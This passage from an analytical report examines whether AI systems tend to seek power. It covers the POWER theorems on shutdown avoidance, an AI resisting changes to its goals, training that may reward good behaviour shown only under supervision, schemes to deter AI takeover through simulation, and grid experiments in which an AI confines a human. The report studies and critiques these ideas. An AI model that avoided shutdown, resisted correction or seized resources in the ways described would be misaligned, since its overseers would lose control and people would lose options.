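Even on the evidential theory, the argument weakens as A learns more. Suppose A has seen how N stronger agents treated weaker ones, knows nothing else about such agents, and treats its own case and C's as two more of the same kind. If K of the N were kind, then by a standard rule for estimating probabilities from few cases, the probability that C will be kind is (K + 2)/(N + 3) if A is kind and (K + 1)/(N + 3) if it isn't. A's own choice therefore shifts the probability by 1/(N + 3), which is a third when there are no earlier cases and one percentage point when there are 97. In the example above, A would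 stop being kind once it had seen seven cases. Human history would supply far more, including many in which the stronger side treated the weaker badly.

*Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* argues more generally that people who use evidential decision theory can influence only what they haven't yet learned about, so information can make them lose power. Once A knows what C will do, A's own behaviour is no longer evidence about C's.

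The machine that Wissner-Gross and Freer described in 2013 couldn't use the argument, because it compares only the paths ahead of it, and whether C is already kind or cruel is the same on every path. The machine would have a reason to be kind only if C might see what it did and respond before the time horizon.

### A stronger agent that watches

If C is watching, A has a reason for restraint even under causal decision theory, because A's behaviour affects how C treats it. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, described a version of this a decade before Wissner-Gross's paper. If we live in a simulation, our simulators may also be simulated, and nobody can be sure of being at the lowest level, where the real computers are. Everyone would have to consider that their simulators might reward or punish them, "based perhaps on moral criteria". Even the civilization at the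 lowest level would have a reason to behave well, which would strengthen everyone else's reason. Bostrom calls the possible result "a kind of universal ethical imperative".

The same circular reasoning can also support selfishness. Suppose each agent gains two futures by exploiting the agents below it and loses five if a stronger agent exploits it. Let q be the probability that a stronger agent exists and treats others as they have treated those below them. Kindness is the better choice if 5q is greater than 2, which means q is above 40 per cent. If everyone expects stronger agents to exploit them whatever they do, q is zero, nobody has a reason to be kind, and the expectation is correct. Universal kindness and universal selfishness are both self-sustaining, and intelligence alone doesn't determine which one an agent is in. Bostrom thought the practical implications of living in a simulation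 were "not all that radical", because our best guide to how our creators have set up the world is still ordinary study of it.

What the stronger agent wants also matters. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, cites the economist Robin Hanson's opposite conclusion, that the possibility of being simulated gives people some reason to enjoy the present, be entertaining and worry less about everyone else. Habdank proposes teaching an AI a story in which the simulation exists to train humanity and would end, along with the AI, if humanity stopped producing useful data. He offers the story as a hypothesis to test, not as a claim about reality. There is some evidence that such beliefs affect behaviour. In stress tests that Habdank describes, the language model Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. But Habdank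 has to supply the simulators' purpose, whereas Wissner-Gross expected selfish machines to work out their reason for kindness by themselves.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a definite reward for sparing humanity. If humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values, humanity would later simulate many societies on the verge of creating AI. Whenever a simulated AI takes over but spares the humans, the simulators would give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that has just taken over can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. If it values planets equally and assigns probability p to being in one, sparing humanity gains it ten planets with probability p and loses it the Earth with probability 1 − p. It should therefore spare humanity if p is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

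One objection is that simulators have no particular reason to reward kindness to humans. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of a species like ours would have an especially good reason to simulate this moment in history, and he promises to put his own resources into the plan if he lives to see that future. Another objection is that humanity may be so unlikely to succeed that the survivors couldn't provide the reward. If success required winning 75 coin tosses in a row, its probability would be less than one in 10²². Matolcsi doubts that the odds are nearly that bad, and thinks we should estimate them from an earlier starting point, such as 200 years ago. His arithmetic is sound, but p depends on the intentions of people who may never exist, and the AI would have to estimate it without any direct evidence.

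A related proposal from 2025, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, would have the simulators remove evidence of the outside world even from mathematics and logic, to keep a clever AI from discovering that it is in a simulation. Matolcsi's plan instead requires the AI to rewrite itself so that it can never harm humans, and to do so before it becomes intelligent enough to discover whether it is in a simulation. The AI fails if it starts testing whether it is in one first. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that we have moral and prudential reasons to respect the norms of any far more powerful beings that may exist. He notes the same weakness, since some of the prudential reasons may depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed civilization would no longer have. Those norms also might not put humans first. *What can we say about the cosmic host*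 objects that Bostrom's assumptions about the motives of aliens and advanced AI need better grounding.

This timing conflicts with the argument from irreversibility. An agent that values its options should put off irreversible steps, such as permanently rewriting its own goals, until it has learned what it can. But Matolcsi's plan rewards the AI only if it commits itself before it investigates. The AI could still decide that the ten planets justify committing early, but its reluctance to take irreversible steps would count against the commitment that keeps people safe.

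Even if the plan worked, it would protect only some human options. Matolcsi asks the AI to let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years and to intervene only as much as necessary to stop them from wiping themselves out. The plan would let the AI take the rest of the universe. People would keep their lives and most of the freedom they have now, but they would lose nearly everything they might have done elsewhere. The AI would also decide when an intervention was necessary.

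## What the power-seeking theorems prove about keeping options open

Most machines have some aim other than keeping their options open, such as winning a game or finding a cure, but they may keep them open anyway because options help with almost anything. That would be a case of instrumental convergence. Turner and colleagues, who introduced POWER, proved a version of it for Markov decision processes.

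### One building and many goals

In a slightly simplified version of their main example, an agent stands in a lobby with three exits, each of which locks behind it. One leads to a closet that the agent can never leave, which represents shutdown. The other two each lead to a pair of rooms. In the right-hand pair, the agent can stay in either room or move between them. In the left-hand pair, it can stay in the lower room but must return there immediately after each visit to the upper room.

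If each state again has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, the closet has a POWER of ½, like the cellar in the cleaning robot's house. Either room on the right has a POWER of ⅔, because the agent can settle in the better of the two. For the lower room on the left, it is

(⅔ + ½γ) / (1 + γ),

which falls from ⅔ towards 7/12 as the agent becomes more patient. If the upper room pays more, the agent can collect that reward only every other step.

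To get a result that doesn't depend on how we draw the rewards, Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and consider every permutation, or way of assigning the same numbers to the states. State s has at least as much POWER as state s′ "for most reward functions" if, whatever numbers we start with, at least as many permutations give s more POWER as give s′ more.

In the building, at least as many reward assignments favour a room on the right as favour the lower room on the left. If an assignment favours the left, swapping the rewards of the two left-hand rooms with those of the two right-hand rooms produces one that favours the right, because the right then offers everything the left offered before and the agent can also stay in the second room. Making the same swap again restores the original assignment, so each assignment that favours the left is matched with a different one that favours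 the right.

The general theorem uses the same reasoning. Here, an option is a record of how often the agent would visit each state under some policy, with later visits counting for less. We make a relabelled copy of a set of options by swapping the names of some states in pairs. If the options at s contain a relabelled copy of the options at s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward functions, however patient the agent is. The copy can leave out options that are not the single best choice for any reward function, such as pacing between two rooms when the agent could stay in the better one.

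### From having options to seeking them

A related theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the world, each of which the agent can reach only by taking that action. If the options after the first action contain a relabelled copy of the options after the second, then the first action is optimal for at least as many permutations of the rewards as the second. In the lobby, going right is therefore optimal at least as often as going left.

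The condition that the two parts are separate is important. Suppose a patient agent can go straight to a corridor with two bedrooms, or to a lounge, where it can stay for good or continue to the corridor. The lounge gives access to three places to stay, including itself, and has a POWER of ¾, while the corridor gives access to two and has a POWER of ⅔. But the agent should go to the lounge only if staying there gives more reward than either bedroom, which happens one time in three. Otherwise it should go straight to the corridor. Turner and colleagues use an example with the same figures to show that optimal agents aren't POWER-seeking by definition.

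They also apply the theorem to a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in it. For most goals, the robot should avoid breaking the vase straight away, because breaking it would remove options and add none. This gives some support to Wissner-Gross's claim that intelligent machines avoid destruction, and extends it to machines that don't care about freedom for its own sake. But the support is limited to acts that only remove options, as breaking the vase does. If removing an obstacle opened up more of the room, the options afterwards might contain a copy of the options before, and the theorem would then imply that the robot should remove it for most goals.

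The theorem gives even less protection against harm that the agent can undo. If the agent can move from s to s′ in one certain step, and back again in another, then

|POWER(s) − POWER(s′)| ≤ (1 − γ) × (highest possible reward − lowest possible reward).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. So if A can lock B up in one step and release B in the next, a patient A has almost the same POWER whether B is currently free or locked up. A would lose more by giving up the ability to lock B up when B gets in the way, which is the standby control that Pettit's doorkeeper has.

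### Shutdown

A perfectly patient agent cares only about its long-run average reward, which depends on where it ends up. Turner and colleagues show that, for most reward functions, such an agent tends to end up in the larger of two sets of lasting states if the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller.

Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, with many alternatives. If an agent can reach and stay in a closet or any of n rooms, each with a different reward, the closet has the best reward in one out of every n + 1 permutations of those rewards. That is one in three with two rooms and one in a thousand with 999. In general, though, the theorem guarantees only that shutdown isn't optimal in more permutations than the alternatives are, and Turner and colleagues leave open whether a world with more such symmetries always has a stronger tendency.

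Under this result, a robot may still rest in the middle of a room for a while, although for most goals it won't stay there for good. It can't come back from shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost enters a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

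If a real machine behaved like this, its designers couldn't count on switching it off when it misbehaved.

### Imperfect and trained agents

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that don't find the best policy, as real agents seldom do. It covers decision procedures that are "retargetable", which means that changing a setting can change which outcome they produce. In one example, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the procedure chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Five of the six settings produce B, even though the procedure isn't maximizing anything. A procedure that chooses A whatever the setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it. If more outcomes keep an agent active than end its activity, most settings of a retargetable procedure will keep it active.

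Training raises a different problem, because nobody picks a trained agent's goal at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider an agent that has learned from rewards and then faces a new situation in which it could shut down. They swap the reward function's values for shutdown and for a state the agent can visit repeatedly. If neither state appeared in training, the swap leaves the agent's training rewards unchanged. In their model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once but can receive the reward for the other state many times. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total, so a patient agent will usually prefer not to shut down.

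The training record therefore can't rule out a goal that makes the agent avoid shutdown. But that doesn't mean training is as likely to produce that goal as the one the designers wanted. A student who has only seen sums with small numbers could have learned a rule that fails for large ones, but most students learn to add. Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion is only as strong as their assumptions about which goals training tends to produce.

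### What the theorems leave out about other people

These results concern a single agent, A, and B is only part of A's environment. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents, but they write that they don't yet formally understand "if, when, or why" agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

The theorems don't cover even the small example of the doorway, in which A had a POWER of 7/12 with B free and ⅔ with B locked away. When B is free, its random movements mean that A's actions lead to mixtures of outcomes, rather than the certain outcomes they have when B is locked away. Relabelling states can't turn a mixture into a certain outcome, so neither set of options contains a copy of the other. We can still show that A has more POWER with B locked away, but only by calculating it directly for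 a particular distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make their conditions hard to satisfy, and other people often cause such events.

### From useful options to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't support the fear that machines will take over. He distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse:

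1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad, a philosopher, has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In the same way, a machine might find power useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

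Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of substituting one premise for another. Their theorems suggest that a machine would resist shutdown, which helps explain why people might fail to stop a machine that was already trying to disempower them. The theorems don't show that machines are likely to try. POWER is the ability to achieve goals, and a machine that wanted to save whales or benefit humanity would seek it too.

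He is right that the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity needs its own argument. But a machine that stops people from switching it off already reduces their influence by removing that option, whatever its other goals are. How much more they would lose depends on what the machine has to do to prevent shutdown, which the theorems don't address.

For his next objection, Thorstad replaces the building's closet with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. The states are harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a relabelled copy of the options in either pair of rooms. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland at least as much as going left or right.

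This leaves a defender of the theorems with two unattractive replies. She can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers could make machines safe by providing one. Or she can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and give them similar values. The second reply is more plausible, but it also undermines the original argument, because if the number of states in Dreamland isn't very informative, neither is the fact that shutdown is only one state.

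The defender could answer that we should count only differences an agent might plausibly care about. A machine that makes paperclips has no use for a thousand kinds of sheep, but it could obtain many different amounts of steel in the world outside. I think most people who worry about shutdown have something like this in mind. But this answer requires a view about which goals machines are likely to have, and the purpose of using permutations in the theorems was to avoid needing one.

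Thorstad's last objection is to counting permutations at all. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, and in 18 of them a crime comes out best. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that he had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, or that inventing more crimes would make him more dangerous, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. He thinks a superintelligent machine could reliably come to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity, even if its training and its capacity for moral learning were imperfect.

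Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that some permutations are more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) goes further and argues that training can reinforce the wrong goals. A system with such goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn a high reward, which would strengthen whatever goals had led to it.

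If so, training is less like raising a child than Thorstad suggests, because trainers reward conduct and can't check motives. But parents can't check motives either, and many children still grow up honest. Theorems about permutations can't settle this dispute, because it is about how training works.

### Agents with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, whom he calls Sia, has random desires. She may care about how she reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For instance, she might hate to interrupt her calculation of the digits of π, even to gain resources that would speed it up. In a single decision between any two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, even when the choice is between seizing resources and leaving them alone.

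Gallow does find three biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act leads to its possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, he measures how little it leaves to chance by

‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + …).

This measure is 1 for an act with one certain outcome and ½ for an act with four equally likely outcomes. If an act has only one possible outcome, its value to Sia could be very high or very low. If it has several, the good and bad ones tend to cancel out. The more certain act is therefore more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's example with three acts, their chances of being best are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

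Causal path entropy ranks the same acts in the opposite order, so Wissner-Gross and Freer's force pushes towards chance, while Sia is slightly biased against it. An unpredictable future is valuable to an agent with ordinary goals only if the agent can influence what happens.

Sia is also biased towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes and her desires are random, today's is her favourite only one time in five, so she waits four times in five. This is close to what Turner and colleagues found. But Gallow warns that having more choices is not the same as staying safe. Suppose Sia can end the game safely or play Russian roulette, with one chance in six of dying, and faces the same choice each time she survives. Most of her available plans begin with a round of roulette, so random desires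 make her more likely to play.

The remaining bias is towards Sia keeping her current desires. If she lets someone change what she wants, her future self may choose something her present self likes less. A machine with this bias would resist designers who tried to give it a kinder objective. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

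None of this convinces Gallow that Sia would probably get rid of humanity. Humans might threaten her future choices, but he suggests that a future without humans could contain very few choices, because other agents who deliberate tend to force more decisions.

This gives some agents a reason to keep people around, and Wissner-Gross could have used it. It would apply even to a machine that didn't need people's help. However, it is a stronger reason not to wipe people out than not to confine them, because a jailer still has to make decisions about the prisoners. Having more decisions to make also doesn't always mean having more options. When B blocks the doorway, A has to decide whether to wait, argue or push, but can no longer simply walk through.

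### Power over everything

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the claim that they would against Gallow and Thorstad. He measures an agent's power by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. If one situation allows every distribution that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the first situation extends the set in every direction, almost every agent will choose it, and would accept at least a small risk to get it. Extra money or computing power might come close to extending the set in this way.

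Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then power may not predict anything. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof uses two situations. With four possible outcomes, they work as follows. In one, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to ½, which leaves ⅙ for each of the others. The better choice depends on how easily the agent is satisfied:

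| | Value to an agent that dislikes only one outcome | Value to an agent that likes only one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | ⅓ |
| Favour one outcome | ⅚ | ½ |

An outcome the agent likes counts as 1 and one it dislikes as 0. An easily satisfied agent dislikes only one outcome and wants to avoid it, while a demanding agent likes only one outcome and wants a better chance of getting it. We can't say which situation an agent would prefer without knowing which kind it is.

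The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could be in a better situation, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about machines with a good chance of getting close to absolute power. It is much less informative about machines in a world of many competing powers, where trying to gain more power is risky and may mean giving up other things they want.

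The more capable a machine is compared with everybody else, the better the theorems predict that it will want control. This is a reason to doubt that greater intelligence will make machines safer. Tarsney allows that a machine might be directly averse to seeking power, as many people are, but he thinks an attraction to power is just as likely if we know nothing about the machine's preferences.

Even absolute power needn't come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that any one of them could get any other topping just by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't give way, he expects power to come at least partly at other people's expense, but he leaves it to others to work out when.

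### When options are the goal

Turner and colleagues' agents keep options open as a means to something else, and most of the agents eventually use those options. An agent with a favourite room keeps its choices open only until it gets there. Gallow imagines a version of Sia whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, in which case hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

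Wissner-Gross and Freer's 2013 proposal makes keeping options open the agent's final goal, so the agent never reaches a point where it has what it wants and can give up its other options. Shutdown leaves it a single path, so it will avoid shutdown whenever it can foresee an alternative that leaves more. We can predict this without counting how many permutations of a reward function favor avoiding shutdown. The theorems show that power-seeking is a tendency across many possible goals, and for the goal in the 2013 proposal it is close to certain.

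Several of the critics' objections are therefore weaker against an agent that cares only about the number or variety of its futures. Thorstad's complaint about counting permutations doesn't apply, because we know what the agent values. Tarsney's proof that situations can't all be ranked by power doesn't help much either, since the agent ranks them by its own numerical measure. Concern for fairness keeps Thorstad from robbing the bank, and a state may spare its rivals because it cares a little about their people, but this agent has no competing values to restrain it.

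Some objections still apply. Having options is not the same as dominating others, and a bid for control can fail and leave the agent with fewer possible futures than it had. Gallow's suggestion that people are a source of choices also applies, if the agent's measure counts the choices people create.

Dreamland is more promising for an agent that values variety for its own sake than it was for Turner and colleagues' agents. A paperclip maker would have no interest in a thousand similar dream states, but this agent would value them despite their similarity. If it can move to any of 1,000 states at every step, each random step adds about 10 bits of path entropy, compared with at most 2 bits in the hall of the cleaning robot's house. The agent might therefore enter Dreamland, stay there and leave everyone else alone.

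The designers would have to make sure that the agent's measure of freedom counted internal states. An agent that counted only the positions of objects in the outside world would see Dreamland as offering little freedom. The designers would also have to keep the computer that runs Dreamland safe. Otherwise, the agent would foresee that someone might unplug the computer and would want to stop that person first.

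A far-sighted agent might also delay entering Dreamland. Suppose it has n steps left. If it enters at once, it has 1,000ⁿ possible paths. If it first spends a step seizing enough hardware to double the size of Dreamland, it has 2,000ⁿ⁻¹. With ten steps left, it should enter at once, but with eleven or more, it should take the hardware first. Dreamland would therefore keep other people safe only if the agent couldn't enlarge it at their expense, or couldn't look far enough ahead to see the benefit. Even then, an agent that spent all its time in Dreamland would be no use to the people who paid for it.

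Training might produce an agent that values options for their own sake, even if nobody intended it. Thorstad describes a system that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well, so where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The keys had turned from a means into an end, although the system was simple and the keys did nobody any harm. He expects more capable systems to make fewer such mistakes. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave good moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system will do in the middle of a task. A better test is to give a system a task that would be easier with access to something its operators have withheld, and see whether it takes that access anyway. If systems with ordinary goals do so,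 that is more direct evidence of instrumental convergence than any count of permutations, because the goals come from actual training. It still wouldn't show that they value access for its own sake. To find that out, we would have to see whether they give it up once the task is done.

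## When one agent's options come at another's expense

An agent that values its options has no reason to take what its neighbours have as long as it can gain more by trading with them. An example original to this report shows how hard that condition is to meet. Suppose A and B each own five units of some resource, and the owner can put each unit to either of two uses. Each unit doubles the number of futures open to its owner, so r units give 2^r futures, or r bits of options. A and B therefore have 32 futures each.

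If A seizes B's units, A has 10 bits, or 1,024 futures, and B has a single future left. If they work together, they can produce 14 units, and an equal share gives each of them 7 bits, or 128 futures. Both would be better off than now. But A considers only its own options, and 10 bits is more than 7, so it seizes B's units. A would cooperate only if the fight used up more than three units, leaving it with fewer than seven. If the fight used up none, joint production would have to exceed 20 units for A to prefer an equal share.

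Seizure can also fail. Suppose it succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves A with nothing, which is a single future. How good the odds must be before A attacks depends on how A counts:

| What A maximizes | Value of attacking | Value of trading | A attacks if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of bits | 10p | 7 | 70% |
| Path entropy of A | 10p + H(p) | 7 | about 60% |
| Average number of futures | 1,024p + (1 − p) | 128 | about 12% |

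H(p) is the entropy of the fight's outcome. Path entropy includes it because an uncertain fight makes A's future more varied, so an agent that maximizes path entropy is more willing to gamble than one that averages bits. An agent that averages the raw number of futures is far more reckless, since 1,024 futures outweigh 128 even at poor odds. We could describe all three agents as keeping as many futures open as possible, but with a 50 per cent chance of winning, the agent that averages the raw number would attack and the other two would trade.

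Without joint production, A and B have ten bits in total however they divide the ten units. Measured in bits, the contest is therefore a constant-sum game, in which A can gain only what B loses.

### POWER in games

Turner and colleagues' theorems about POWER concern a single agent. In 2021, Jacob Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, extended the measure to several agents in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. This is difficult because what one agent can achieve depends on what the others do. Turner had first thought of defining power as what a player could enforce against everyone else's best efforts, but decided this wasn't quite right. Stavrianos's definition takes the other players' strategies as given and measures how well a player could respond to them.

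Each player i begins with a type, tᵢ, which represents its goal. The players know how likely each combination of types is. A strategy says how a player acts for each type it might have, and σ stands for the strategies of all the players together. Player i's POWER is

POWERᵢ(σ) = E[max Rᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)].

Rᵢ is the reward player i can expect if it has type tᵢ and takes action aᵢ while the others follow their strategies, σ₋ᵢ. The maximum is over player i's actions, and E averages over its possible types. Player i's actual choices affect the other players' POWER but not its own.

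The theorem applies to constant-sum games. If the rewards always add up to c, then

POWER₁(σ) + POWER₂(σ) + … ≥ c,

and the two sides are equal exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof is short. A player's POWER is at least as large as the reward it actually expects, because its best response can't be worse than what it is doing. The actual rewards add up to c, so the POWERs add up to c or more. They add up to exactly c only if everyone is already responding as well as possible.

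In a game of hide-and-seek, for example, A hides in one of two rooms, B searches one of them, and the winner gets a reward of 1. If both choose at random, neither can win more than half the time, so each has a POWER of ½ and the total is 1. If A always hides in the left room while B still chooses at random, A's POWER stays at ½, but B could win every time by searching there, so B's POWER is 1 and the total rises to 1.5. If B also always searches the left room, A could escape every time by switching rooms, so A's POWER is also 1 and the total is 2.

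Stavrianos concludes that power becomes increasingly scarce as agents get smarter and take more of their opportunities. In hide-and-seek, though, the number of rewards never changes, and smarter play only removes each player's chance to exploit the other's mistakes. One reader of the post disliked the implication that players have more total power when they all play worse, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Giving B a lamp that lets it check both rooms shows more directly how one side gains at the other's expense, because B's POWER at equilibrium rises from ½ to 1 while A's falls from ½ to 0.

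Another commenter found the theorem obvious, because playing better in such a game leaves the other players less room to get what they want. Turner replied that people had also found instrumental convergence intuitive before anyone proved results about it, and that the new result uses a notion of power that mirrors the single-agent one. The exact statement had also surprised him, since he had expected the total to be constant whatever the players did. Both have a point, but neither the theorem nor the intuition shows how often real interactions are constant-sum. The theorem applies to the contest for ten units but not once A and B can produce 14.

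At the opposite extreme, all players want exactly the same thing. Stavrianos suspects, but doesn't prove, that the sum of their POWERs then equals the sum of what each could have in the best case. This can't be true of every equilibrium, because players who share a goal can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two robots each get 10 if both go to the right-hand gate, 1 if both go to the left-hand gate, and nothing if they separate. If both always go left, neither gains by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 1 although the best case is 10.

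Power can also be unevenly spread among agents that share a goal. Li and Dennis warn in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that training a team of agents only on a common task can concentrate power. A single agent could then ruin the result for everyone by failing or turning hostile. They propose penalizing such concentration during training.

A follow-up project looked for a number that would place any game between these extremes. It rests on two inequalities:

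actual total reward ≤ highest possible total ≤ sum of each player's own highest reward.

The gap on the left measures failed coordination. The gap on the right measures misalignment, since it is zero when one outcome is best for every player. If A and B can work together, their highest possible total is 14 bits, while each player's own best outcome gives that player 10 bits, so the misalignment is 20 − 14 = 6 bits. Without joint production, it is 10 bits. If A seizes B's units when joint production was possible, the actual total is 10 bits instead of 14, and the missing 4 bits are the coordination failure. The project didn't present this as the only correct measure of alignment, and it left the connection to POWER for later work.

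Turner has since attached a warning to his own copy of Stavrianos's post. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as a trained system's goal, because rewards shape what a system learns without specifying its goals. The theorem still holds for players with the goals it describes, but two programs trained on constant-sum rewards might not pursue constant-sum goals.

### A person and a machine on a grid

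Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, and earlier posts in the same series, studied the large middle ground between identical and opposed goals. They simulated two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, that move around a grid at the same time. They proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the human a random goal and let it learn the best policy for that goal while the AI moved at random. This represents a person who has adapted to a world without advanced AI.
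2. They fixed the human's policy and let the AI learn the best policy for its own goal against it. They assume that the AI learns so much faster than the human that the human seems to stand still.
3. They repeated this for many pairs of goals and calculated each agent's POWER, its average success from each starting position.

The human's POWER therefore measures how well its old habits work after the AI has adapted to them.

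Harris and Suo varied how similar the two agents' goals were by giving them the same goal with probability β and unrelated goals otherwise. They calculated α, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs across all starting positions. A negative α means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

When the human and the AI had identical goals on a three-by-three grid, α was 1. The human had slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914). An agent can therefore benefit more from the freedom of movement of a more capable agent with exactly the same goals than from its own.

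When the goals were unrelated, α fell to about −0.5, and the human had less POWER when the AI had more places to go. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". α rose to zero when β was about 0.2, so the goals had to overlap somewhat just to cancel out the conflict. This threshold depends on how the experimenters mix the two kinds of goals.

The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was, because the AI had learned to exploit the human's fixed habits. The human was worse off when the AI had many options, but the AI had little to gain by confining the human.

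That changed in a larger experiment, a maze with 31 cells. At first the agents could pass through each other. Then Harris and Suo forbade them to occupy the same cell, so that each could block the other's way. With unrelated goals, the correlation between the agents' POWERs was:

| | Agents can pass through each other | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
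| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking slightly reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Both lost options when they stood next to each other, so both benefited from keeping apart. But blocking made the conflict worse when the agents were far-sighted. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in the maze's dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to trap it there. Signs of this advantage appeared quite abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9, which surprised the researchers.

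So foresight, which held Charlesworth and Turner's flock together, can also teach a machine to confine people.

The agents' rewards were "unrelated" only in a limited sense. Harris and Suo gave each agent a separate random reward for every combination of their two positions, so each time the AI moved, every cell took on a new value for the human. Each agent therefore cared as much about the other's position as about its own. If each had cared only about its own position, and they could pass through each other, neither would have affected the other and α would have been exactly zero.

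The conflict in the simplest experiments therefore comes from goals that concern the other agent. Such goals are plausible, since people often care where their neighbours build or what they burn. But two agents with unrelated private projects and plenty of room wouldn't conflict in this way. Trapping the human probably helped the AI for a similar reason, since an agent whose reward depends on two positions benefits from controlling both.

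Harris and Suo acknowledge that they rely on anecdotal examples, which show that such conflicts can occur but not how common they are. Real rewards are probably sparser than their uniformly random ones, and early tests suggested that the AI's behaviour while the human was learning mattered considerably. They also call the correlation between goals a crude measure of alignment. Two agents could agree about nearly everything even if the AI's favourite outcome was the human's worst. In the introduction to the series, Harris limits its main conclusion to "the settings we looked at".

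### Interference without theft

Agents can also reduce each other's options without taking anything. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, the source of the experiment with two joined pendulums, models this as interference between radio transmitters, with B's actions as extra noise on A's line to its own future. For a single quantity that A wants to control, the method reduces to

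empowerment of A = ½ log₂(1 + S/(N + I)) bits.

S is the strength of A's influence, N is the ordinary noise and I is the interference from B. If S is 15 and N is 1, A has 2 bits when B is absent. If B adds interference of 4, A has 1 bit. B can interfere just by moving something that A is trying to move, even if B wants nothing that belongs to A.

The formula also implies that A could regain its lost bit by strengthening its own influence, moving away from B or weakening B. Knowing what B is about to do might also help, as it did in the doorway example. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv had already found in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* that the empowerment of two agents on a grid depends on how much they interact and how much information they share.

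Agents that interfere with one another can all end up worse off. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents with no common objective received correct information about a service that had recovered. Because they all saw the same evidence and decided in similar ways, they tended to make the same choice at the same time, which congested the service. In a related group task, giving the agents a shared identifier made them unanimous, whereas giving them private random numbers helped them choose differently from one another and brought their losses close to those of agents choosing independently.

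Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that the effect of more sophisticated agents depends on how much of a resource they have to share. Seven small language models repeatedly chose whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. Each model predicted demand from how many had used the resource recently. If demand stayed within capacity, the users won a point and the others lost one, and if demand exceeded capacity, the scores were reversed.

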